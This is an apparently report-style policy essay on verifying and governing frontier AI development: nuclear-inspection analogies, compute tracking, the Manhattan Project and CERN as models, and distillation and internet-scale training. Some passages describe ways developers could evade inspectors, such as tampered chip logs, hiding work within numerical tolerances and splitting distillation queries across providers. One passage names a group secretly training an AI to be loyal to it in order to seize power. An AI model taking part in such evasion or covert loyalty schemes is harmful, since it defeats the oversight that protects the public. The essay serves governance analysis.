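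Other differences favour the nuclear inspector. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk much in decades, whereas developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so a compute threshold goes out of date. Enrichment leaves particles that a cotton wipe can pick up years later, but a training run leaves no physical trace of that kind. A chip can also train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, so an inspector who counts chips learns only who could have trained a frontier model, and has to find out what the chips were doing to learn who did.

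### Finding the buildings

Large data centres are at least hard to hide. With their servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substation and cooling equipment, and the local electricity company knows about the demand. An enrichment plant that can make a bomb's worth of uranium a year needs far less power, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow.

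A developer could spread training over several smaller sites, though this would slow it somewhat. But even if a data centre were visible from space, an inspector could not learn much by looking at it. Chips serving an online shop look the same as chips training a model to attack computer networks, and the operator could switch from one use to the other without any physical change.

### The line between permitted and forbidden

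The IAEA's job depends on a fairly clear definition of a violation. Nuclear material that should be in a civilian plant is either there or missing. The definition isn't perfect, since a country can enrich uranium for a power station and later enrich it further for a bomb, but inspectors can measure how far the enrichment has gone.

Nobody can measure how military a model is. The Pentagon's version of Claude came from the same technology as the one Anthropic sold to businesses. A model that finds security holes for a bank to repair can also find them for an attacker. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible". His reasons included secrecy, the very large number of users, and how quickly the technology spreads into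 other systems.

His objection is strong against a treaty on how people use AI, but weaker against one on large training runs. Very few organisations carry out such runs. To check a rule such as "no run above 10²⁶ operations without an outside safety test", an inspector would need only a count of operations and proof of a test, and would not have to decide whether a model is civilian. The difficult judgement would then be in the test itself, and AI has no fixed, agreed point at which danger begins, like the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

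The comparison is also weak because the NPT mainly requires inspections of countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An IAEA for frontier AI would have to focus on the countries that are ahead, because they most need inspection. If the United States and China had the nuclear powers' exemption, inspectors would spend their time in countries that train few or no frontier models.

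Treaties between the two superpowers may therefore be a better precedent. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side to inspect the other's strategic forces eighteen times a year. Both rivals had the weapons, and each had a strong interest in seeing what the other was doing. The treaties also depended on relations staying tolerable. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

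### What members would get in return

Countries accepted nuclear inspection partly because they received benefits in return. The IAEA helps its members with power stations, cancer treatment and crop research, and the NPT promises them access to peaceful technology. A country without a bomb also gains some assurance that its neighbours aren't building one.

An AI agency could offer similar rewards, such as advanced chips, time on large computers, or early access to tested models. Similarly, the September statement calls for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI. This could be a good bargain for Kenya or Moldova, which both signed the statement, because they have no frontier developers to inspect and so would give up little.

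The bargain offers less to countries that already have what they need. They would have to admit inspectors from rival states to their most valuable laboratories, and would mainly gain knowledge of each other's work. Open-weight models reduce the value of the reward for everyone else, because a country can download a good model without joining. An agency would have to offer something that countries can't download, most obviously chips. But it would have no chips of its own, so it would depend on the United States and a few other countries to make sales conditional on inspection.

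### Checking a training run without seeing the secrets

If the bargain held and inspectors could enter, they would have to confirm what the chips had done without learning how to build the model, because no company will hand its weights to a foreign official. Researchers have worked on this problem for several years.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method for inspecting AI training. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would record the training run in detail, including the data and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the developer's record, and repeat small pieces of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large stock outside the system.

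Random checks would be effective even with a small sample. If 32,000 chips on a register of five million had been used in a secret run, inspectors who examined 500 chips at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. The IAEA uses similar statistics to decide how many containers to open. But the 96% figure assumes that the chips used in the run are on the register and that nobody has altered their logs.

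To protect secrets, inspectors could check the training run on computers that both sides had examined beforehand, in a room with no outside connection. The computers would report only whether the run matched the declaration. Nuclear inspectors have experimented with comparable devices, which confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. But two runs of the same AI training step often give slightly different results, because chips add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to allow for these differences, and a clever developer might hide something within that allowance.

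Other tools check where a chip is or what passes between chips. A location check sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 km away. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software for locating its chips. A monitor on the network cables could also help. A large training run requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers usually does, so a limit on traffic between groups of chips could make a secret run impractically slow.

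Mauricio Baker and others bring these methods together in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describing six approaches that could back one another up. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools are unbuilt or untested against serious attempts to defeat them.

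Much work remains. Chips would need logs that survive an attack by a government with physical possession of the chips, which is much harder than stopping an ordinary thief. Rivals would have to agree on which computers to trust for the checks. Companies have installed millions of chips without the necessary features, and the parties to an agreement would have to replace them, add monitors, or wait for them to wear out.

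Governments could start with site visits, electricity records, customs data and interviews, which need no new technology. Staff may be the best source, since a large secret training run needs many skilled people and any of them might talk. The Paris Declaration commits governments to confidential channels for whistleblowers, but it doesn't give an engineer in one country a protected way to report to inspectors from another. These methods would probably catch a careless cheat, but a determined government could pressure its engineers, falsify electricity records and keep inspectors out, much as Iraq did before 1991.

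Even a perfect inspection of the chips would confirm only how a developer trained a model. It would not show that the model was safe, and it would help even less in deciding whether a city should point its cameras at a demonstration. An ethics steward with inspectors would still need separate ways to judge the safety of models and how they are used.

### What inspectors would find in the four countries

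In the four-country case, suppose B had admitted inspectors before the company began training. They could have counted the chips, confirmed how long the run lasted and, if the logs worked, established that the published weights came from that run. They could also have checked whether the company tested the model before release. Nobody outside the company can confirm all of this today.

If the university in C modified the model on 64 chips for a week, it used about 1.5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/6,500 of California's threshold. An inspectorate built to monitor large training runs would have no reason to visit. The agency in D trained nothing, so its computers would fall outside the inspectorate's mandate even if the agency were a civilian body willing to let inspectors in.

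## A single project and the comparison with the Manhattan Project and CERN

A steward that built frontier AI itself would know what had been built without having to inspect other developers' work. It could also train its ethical rules into the models directly instead of persuading other developers to follow them. People who propose this usually cite the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both involved large machines and many physicists, but they have little else in common.

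### How the Manhattan Project worked

Until 1942, American research on the bomb was a collection of university projects under a government science office. Groups at Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago and the University of Virginia each had their own method for making bomb material. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, recounts how the Army Corps of Engineers took over in 1942 because the work now needed factories and tight security. In September the army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen building the Pentagon. Two months later a committee from the army, the navy and the science office cancelled Virginia's centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the other methods to full-scale construction without pilot plants.

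By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, which made it comparable in size to the American car industry. Private contractors did most of the building and ran the plants.

| Site | Work | Main contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | Stone & Webster and Tennessee Eastman (Y-12 plant); Kellex and Union Carbide (K-25 plant) |
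| Hanford, Washington state | Making plutonium | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | University of California |

These organisations cooperated partly because the government paid for everything and was the only possible customer. Even so, DuPont agreed only after a telephone call from President Franklin Roosevelt, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Critics had called the company a war profiteer after the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and let the government keep the patents.

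Groves also had wartime powers that no peacetime agency has. He could claim scarce materials ahead of other users, and the army cleared families off about 59,000 acres of Tennessee to build Oak Ridge. When copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind its magnets.

Groves divided the work into compartments, so people knew only what their own jobs required. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, because it freed Groves from ordinary political considerations. The secrecy was less effective against spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, and other agents kept Soviet intelligence informed.

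Sometimes Groves himself didn't know what was happening in the project. In autumn 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had a team building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago, and told neither Groves nor the scientific committee in charge. When they found out, they spent several days satisfying themselves that the experiment would not run out of control in the middle of a city.

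### Scattered sites under one command

The Manhattan Project doesn't show that a steward can coordinate independent rivals. One office did coordinate companies, universities and the army across a continent, but the work was decentralised only geographically. None of the contractors had its own bomb to sell, and a university group that lost Groves's support had nowhere else to take its work. The groups did compete to have their methods chosen, but the committee that chose among them could quickly end that competition, as it did when it dropped the centrifuge.

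AI companies have their own capital, customers and shareholders. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American national income in a year, or roughly $125 billion in today's terms. A few American technology companies together already spend more than that each year, mostly on data centres. A rival government project of that size would be one large developer among several.

It might instead try to recreate Groves's position by law. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act might be enough. The Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By sending all the advanced chips to one project, the president could in effect stop frontier training everywhere else in the country without nationalising any company. She adds that experts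 dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Using the Act against the whole industry would be a much bigger step than Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic, and it would still have no effect on developers in China.

Central command can also discard good ideas. Cancelling the centrifuge in 1942 was sensible, since there was a war on and vibration kept breaking the parts, but it later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Other researchers were free to return to it after the war. If a single AI project dropped a promising approach to safety while the law barred everyone else from frontier work, there might be nobody to pick it up.

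### Who decided how to use the bomb

The scientists who pressed for the project feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Almost everyone at Los Alamos stayed, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist there, left because of this finding and agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson convened an Interim Committee of officials and science administrators, with four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, as advisers. The members discussed over lunch whether to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese first and decided against it, because the bomb might fail or Japan might move American prisoners into the area. They concluded that the United States should drop the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

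In June a group led by the physicist James Franck at the Chicago laboratory disagreed. The Franck Report argued that using the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could stop one. The four advisers replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war, and on 21 June the committee sided with them. One of its members, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, changed his mind within a week and asked that Japan receive a few days' warning.

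Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project by persuading Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt, tried to reach President Truman directly. His petition of July 1945, which had seventy signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, which led through Compton to Groves, who held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. By the time Groves released it, Stimson and the army's chief of staff had issued the order to bomb, which Groves had drafted.

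An essay on the news site Common Dreams says that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. That is fair for Szilard's petition but less so for the Franck Report, which did get an answer. The final decision also belonged to an elected president, and historians still disagree about whether a demonstration would have worked. The procedure was weak because dissenters could appeal only to the people running the project, and nobody outside it knew enough to take up their case. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, but the public didn't know about the bomb or the poll.

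### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Manhattan Project handed its plants and laboratories to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), on 1 January 1947. At first the commission had a near monopoly on nuclear work in the United States. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and keeping it safe.

There was a reasonable case for having the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promote and regulate nuclear power, because it employed most of the people who understood reactors and a separate regulator would have had to borrow them. But each new power station that counted as a success for the promotional staff gave the regulatory staff more work and worry. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's procedures for reviewing the environmental effects of reactors made a mockery of a new environmental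 law. At hearings the next year on emergency cooling systems, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules were adequate.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while another agency took over research and weapons production. A steward that built AI would both develop and regulate the technology, as the AEC had, and would also judge whether its own models were ethical. Its budget and prestige would depend on those models, so it would be constantly tempted to approve them.

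### What CERN does differently

Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, partly because none of them could afford to match American accelerators alone. CERN now has about 25 member states, which contribute roughly in proportion to national income and have one vote each on the governing council. Under the convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its computer scientists had invented to help physicists share information.

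CERN's arrangement suits research very well. Its members want knowledge that none of them can sell or use as a weapon, so they have little reason to hide it from one another, and they share the cost of a machine that few would build alone. AI developers, by contrast, already have their own machines, and their products are worth a great deal of money. CERN's openness would also be risky for a frontier laboratory, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model might cause harm, unlike publishing a paper about a new particle.

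CERN also has no authority over anyone else's laboratory. It can exclude a country from its own experiments, as it largely did with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine, but it could not have stopped Russia from building an accelerator at home. An AI body modelled on CERN could set an example by developing its own AI carefully, but it could not make other developers follow it.

Even CERN has had to assess the safety of its own work. Before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the machine would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of them its own, to assess the risk, and outside scientists reviewed their work. The main argument was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. This was reassuring because anyone could check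 it. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable natural experiment to cite.

### What the AI proposals would build

People use the names "Manhattan Project" and "CERN" for AI plans with very different aims. The best-known "Manhattan Project" for AI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission suggested long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and data centre companies, which would remain privately owned. It said very little about safety or ethics.

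The US government has since started a project with a similar label but a different purpose. In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy will use AI to try to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). According to NETL, one of the department's 17 national laboratories, the plan is to connect supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments from the laboratories, industry and universities on one platform. The mission's director, Darío Gil, called it "our generation's Manhattan or Apollo scale project" (Nextgov, 2025, *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities*).

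So far the Genesis Mission has been much smaller than the Manhattan Project. By October 2026, in its first year, it had chosen 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the larger awards announced that month came to $159 million. That is less than a third of the $512 million the army paid for the K-25 plant alone, before adjusting for eighty years of inflation. Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy, but this includes computing credits and access to models as well as cash.

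The mission's future also depends on Congress. Most of its public money comes from the department's ordinary research budget, according to the think tank IFP. President Trump's 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office but no separate sum for Genesis. Gil said in June that the mission would last only if Congress wrote it into law and spent more on science (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). In November he denied reports that his office had diverted money from other research. Groves had the president's backing and did not have to argue over funding in this way.

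In practice, Genesis is a research programme that relies on AI companies for help and has no authority over them. Its purpose is closer to CERN's than to the Manhattan Project's, although part of its funding goes to the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. CERN's convention would not allow such funding.

"CERN for AI" is an equally loose label. In February 2025 the European Commission used it for a plan to build "gigafactories", large computing centres that many European companies and scientists could share to train their own models. Other versions would set up a public laboratory to work on safety, much like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described. All these versions would leave private developers free to continue their own work.

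In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would combine a single facility with a global moratorium on other large training runs. Member states would pay for the facility and share the benefits, and companies could still build narrower systems. The proposal leaves open the hardest part, which is how to persuade governments to accept the moratorium.

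An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation describes a "Manhattan Project" that is much closer to a steward for a decentralised field. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. This would differ greatly from the original Manhattan Project, since the companies would remain rivals and could presumably leave.

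| Proposal | Main aim | What other developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission's programme | Reach AGI before China | Carry on, some with government contracts |
| Genesis Mission | Speed up American science | Carry on, some as partners |
| "CERN for AI" plans | Share compute or public research | Carry on |
| MAGIC | Build advanced AI safely in one place | Stop training above a limit |
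| Foundation for American Innovation's project | Agree on safety among leading companies | Carry on, but disclose plans |

### Less racing and better security

Two companies competing to release a model have a reason to cut testing short, and merging them would remove that reason. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees but argues that the benefit is likely to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, much as Berkeley and Columbia did in 1942. Governments can also reduce racing without a merger, by regulating the companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

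The effect on competition with China is even less certain. If the United States combined its companies' compute, it might extend its lead enough to slow down for safety. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own developers in response. Politicians who had presented the project to voters as a race would also find it hard to pause it when it was close to completion.

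A single project might protect its models from theft better, because it would have fewer systems to defend and closer help from the government's security agencies. But it would also be a far more valuable target, and Forethought notes that a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. The Manhattan Project's secrets leaked even though Oak Ridge alone had more than 5,000 guards and police by 1945.

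### Provoking rivals

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national project could defeat its own purpose. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps enough to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. If so, China and Russia would have good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded.

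Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but data centres of that size are very hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe that they were likely to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing the models have more reason to use force. Concentrating the work in a few places would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

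The fighting might start over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

This argument depends on the advantage being sudden and overwhelming. If AI strengthened armies gradually, as electricity and engines did, rivals would have less reason to attack, but the case for a crash programme would also be weaker. The argument is strong against the US-China Commission's plan, which is openly a race, but much weaker against Genesis, and weaker still against an international project that included China. Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement between states not to build superintelligence, with outside verification.

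### Power in one place

Merging the developers would also remove most of the people able to check them. Forethought points out that rival companies have the expertise to spot wrongdoing in each other's work and an incentive to expose it. A single project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public and would probably work more closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use the most capable AI to seize power, or secretly train it to be loyal to the group itself.

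The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a milder example. Anthropic could refuse to permit mass surveillance because it was a separate company, and two courts heard the case because the government had punished an outsider. If the government had run the country's only AI project, the same disagreement might have remained an internal matter.

Private development concentrates power too. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of frontier companies to the American president. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and each company head can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Voters can at least remove a president, but nationalisation would give control of AI to someone who already commands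 the armed forces, and leave fewer independent people who could object.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should run a single project, but proposes ways to make one safer. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could forbid the project to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

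Staff would also have a formal way to dissent. A representative could argue an employee's case without revealing the employee's name, and the project would have to record and resolve the complaint. This process would have served Szilard much better than sending his petition to Truman through Groves.

These proposals are good and would have corrected some of the AEC's faults. But they depend on the project still obeying its board once it is far more powerful than anyone outside it. Forethought had not seen a plan for checks and balances that looked nearly strong enough to ensure this. Rival companies limit one another whether they want to or not, but a government can repeal the limits it sets on itself. Forethought is very uncertain about the whole question, but its best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

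Some people who fear superintelligence want many companies developing AI instead of a single project. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. That would make it harder for any one group to get far ahead, but it would also give many more developers the means to do damage.

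A single builder seems an especially poor choice for ethics, as opposed to safety, because it would have to settle in one set of models questions that France and New York, or Austria and the Pentagon, have reasonably answered differently. Several developers can at least build models that answer them in different ways.

### The builder in four countries

In the four-country case, suppose A had merged its AI companies into a national project. The project would have treated the weights as a state secret, so the university in C would have had nothing to modify. The agency in D would have had to buy its model from A, with A's ethical choices built in, or go without. This arrangement would have prevented this particular accident, but C and D might have resented it.

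A laboratory like CERN would have published its results, and the university could have downloaded the model and changed it just as before.

MAGIC could have stopped the company's original training run if A and B were members and the run was above the limit. If the company had released its weights before the consortium existed, the copies would still be in circulation. The university's week of computing on 64 chips would be far below any likely limit. The consortium could offer D a safer model of its own, but somebody would still have to find out what the agency was using it for.

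## What one body could see of decentralised development

AI development is too dispersed for one body to track at some stages, but not at others. The stages run from making chips and owning data centres, through training frontier models, to modifying open-weight models and deploying them. It is easy to find out who makes the world's AI chips, because almost all the best ones come from a single company, but hard to find out what one agency does with a model it has downloaded.

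### Chips

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, both for Nvidia and for rivals such as AMD, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Researchers had no legal right to demand records, so they inferred that total from revenue figures, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. A steward that could read the sales ledgers of four or five companies would get a much better figure.

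Governments can use this concentration as leverage. US export controls already limit what China can buy and make. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the AI chips China's Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. That share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Governments could also make chip sales conditional on registration or inspection.

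That condition would apply only to chips not yet sold, which sounds like a serious weakness when companies have already installed millions. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continues, the chips sold in the latest year make up this share of all the computing power ever sold:

1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

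A condition imposed today would therefore cover about 60% of the world's stock after one year and 84% after two, even if nobody retired an old chip.

Only a few governments have this leverage, though, and buyers find ways around it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, and enough for about twenty simultaneous frontier training runs at the 32,000 chips per run calculated earlier. Some of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported sending only $0.6 billion. A central body that received both countries' records could routinely spot such mismatches.

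### Data centres

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and less than a fifth to all other countries.

Counting data centres is less useful. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States and 449 in China, but warns that the counts don't reflect size. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

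Even a perfect register of chip owners would not show who was using the chips. The big cloud companies rent out computing power as well as using it, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading frontier developers. Epoch AI also explains that US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. To identify users, a steward would need the cloud companies' private customer lists. It would have less information about China, where data on computing clusters are so patchy that the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures as lower bounds.

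### Training

Companies also dominate training. Stanford HAI uses a list of "notable" models that Epoch AI picks by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. The 2025 list has 95 models.

| Who developed it | Notable models, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities alone | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

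Governments have no category of their own, so they account for at most the two models under "other". A secret military model would not be on the list. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models. Fifty of the models came from the United States and 30 from China. These two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg that uses the same database.

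The largest public-interest projects are still far below the frontier. In September 2026 Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced what it called the largest open training run in history, on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Anyone can follow the run live. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time, and it was to train on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the active parameters and the tokens:

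6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a fortieth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

So a steward would know which companies to ask about frontier training, but it might not get answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their leading models are, how much data they trained them on or how long training took. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code. The most capable systems, which a steward would most want to see, are now the least transparent.

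### Modification and deployment

Once models are released, there is too much development for one body to review. By 2025, developers had 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and uploads to Hugging Face had tripled since 2023. Most of these would be of no interest to a steward, but it would have to check them all to find the few that were.

A user may not need a data centre either. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. A company that sells access to a closed model has customer accounts and often logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has neither for copies people run on their own machines.

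Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that most questions about governing AI arise at this stage, and that the people who use a system produce the knowledge needed to answer them. Oncologists learn how an AI tool fails in cancer care by using it on patients, so a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. This is a good reason for a steward not to write the rules for cancer wards, but a weaker reason for it not to collect the oncologists' findings. Without a steward collecting them, a hospital in Leeds has no way of hearing about a fault that doctors in Osaka have already noticed.

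### Released weights

A steward that watched only the largest developers would lose track of some abilities as they spread. Abilities spread most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weight model, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers tend to choose benchmarks that flatter their own models, but customers also seem to think something has changed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many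 of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

Developers outside China publish weights too, including Mistral in France. Epoch AI lists two American examples: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026 with some restrictions on its use. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

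If the US government wanted to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work, it would first have to find out where they are used. An American company can download a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot without telling the developer or the government, and it may have built the model into a product under another name.

A steward could still see a good deal when models are released. Only a few organisations publish weights near the frontier, and they usually announce it, so a small team could test every important open-weight model within days. But the steward couldn't rely on the safeguards it found. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove them.

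### Distillation

Other developers can also copy a model's abilities when the company that made it never publishes its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Imitating good answers takes much less compute than discovering how to produce them. Epoch AI gives an early example from 2019, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the compute used to train the original.

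In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much distillation contributes to progress overall. Epoch AI thinks it helps explain why developers need less and less compute, but notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

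Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is a problem for any steward that tracks compute, because the operations spent on the strong model don't appear in the weaker developer's total. Inspectors in the data centre would see a fairly small training run and might have no reason to ask where the data came from. The company that sold the answers has the best evidence, because it can look for accounts asking questions in suspicious patterns. A distiller could split its questions among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that none of them noticed much. A central body that received reports from all three would be more likely to notice. If the strong model has open weights, however, the distiller can run it privately, and nobody else would see the questions.

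### Training over the internet

Most plans for tracking AI assume that a large training run needs a large building. Some developers are trying to do without one by connecting computers in many places over the internet.

The main difficulty is communication between chips, which constantly exchange weight adjustments during ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Developers get round this by having each computer train alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of its changes.

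Covenant-72B was the largest such run by compute when its developers reported it in March 2026. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant held a full copy of the 72-billion-parameter model and trained it for 30 steps on its own share of the data. Each participant then kept 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded them heavily and uploaded the result, which was more than 146 times smaller than the full set. The participants downloaded one another's changes, averaged them and began again. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, so software scored the contributions by checking whether they improved the model. The software marked down participants whose changes helped more with random data than with their assigned data, since that suggested copying.

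The finished Covenant-72B model scored 67.1% on a standard test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of similar size trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data centre, scored 65.6%. Clark (2026) says in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned now.

By the same rule of thumb as before, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about 200 times fewer than California's threshold, but about half of the 10²⁴ at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. Their other test, which applies to data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, would not have covered the run either, since by Clark's count it had around 20 participants with eight chips each.

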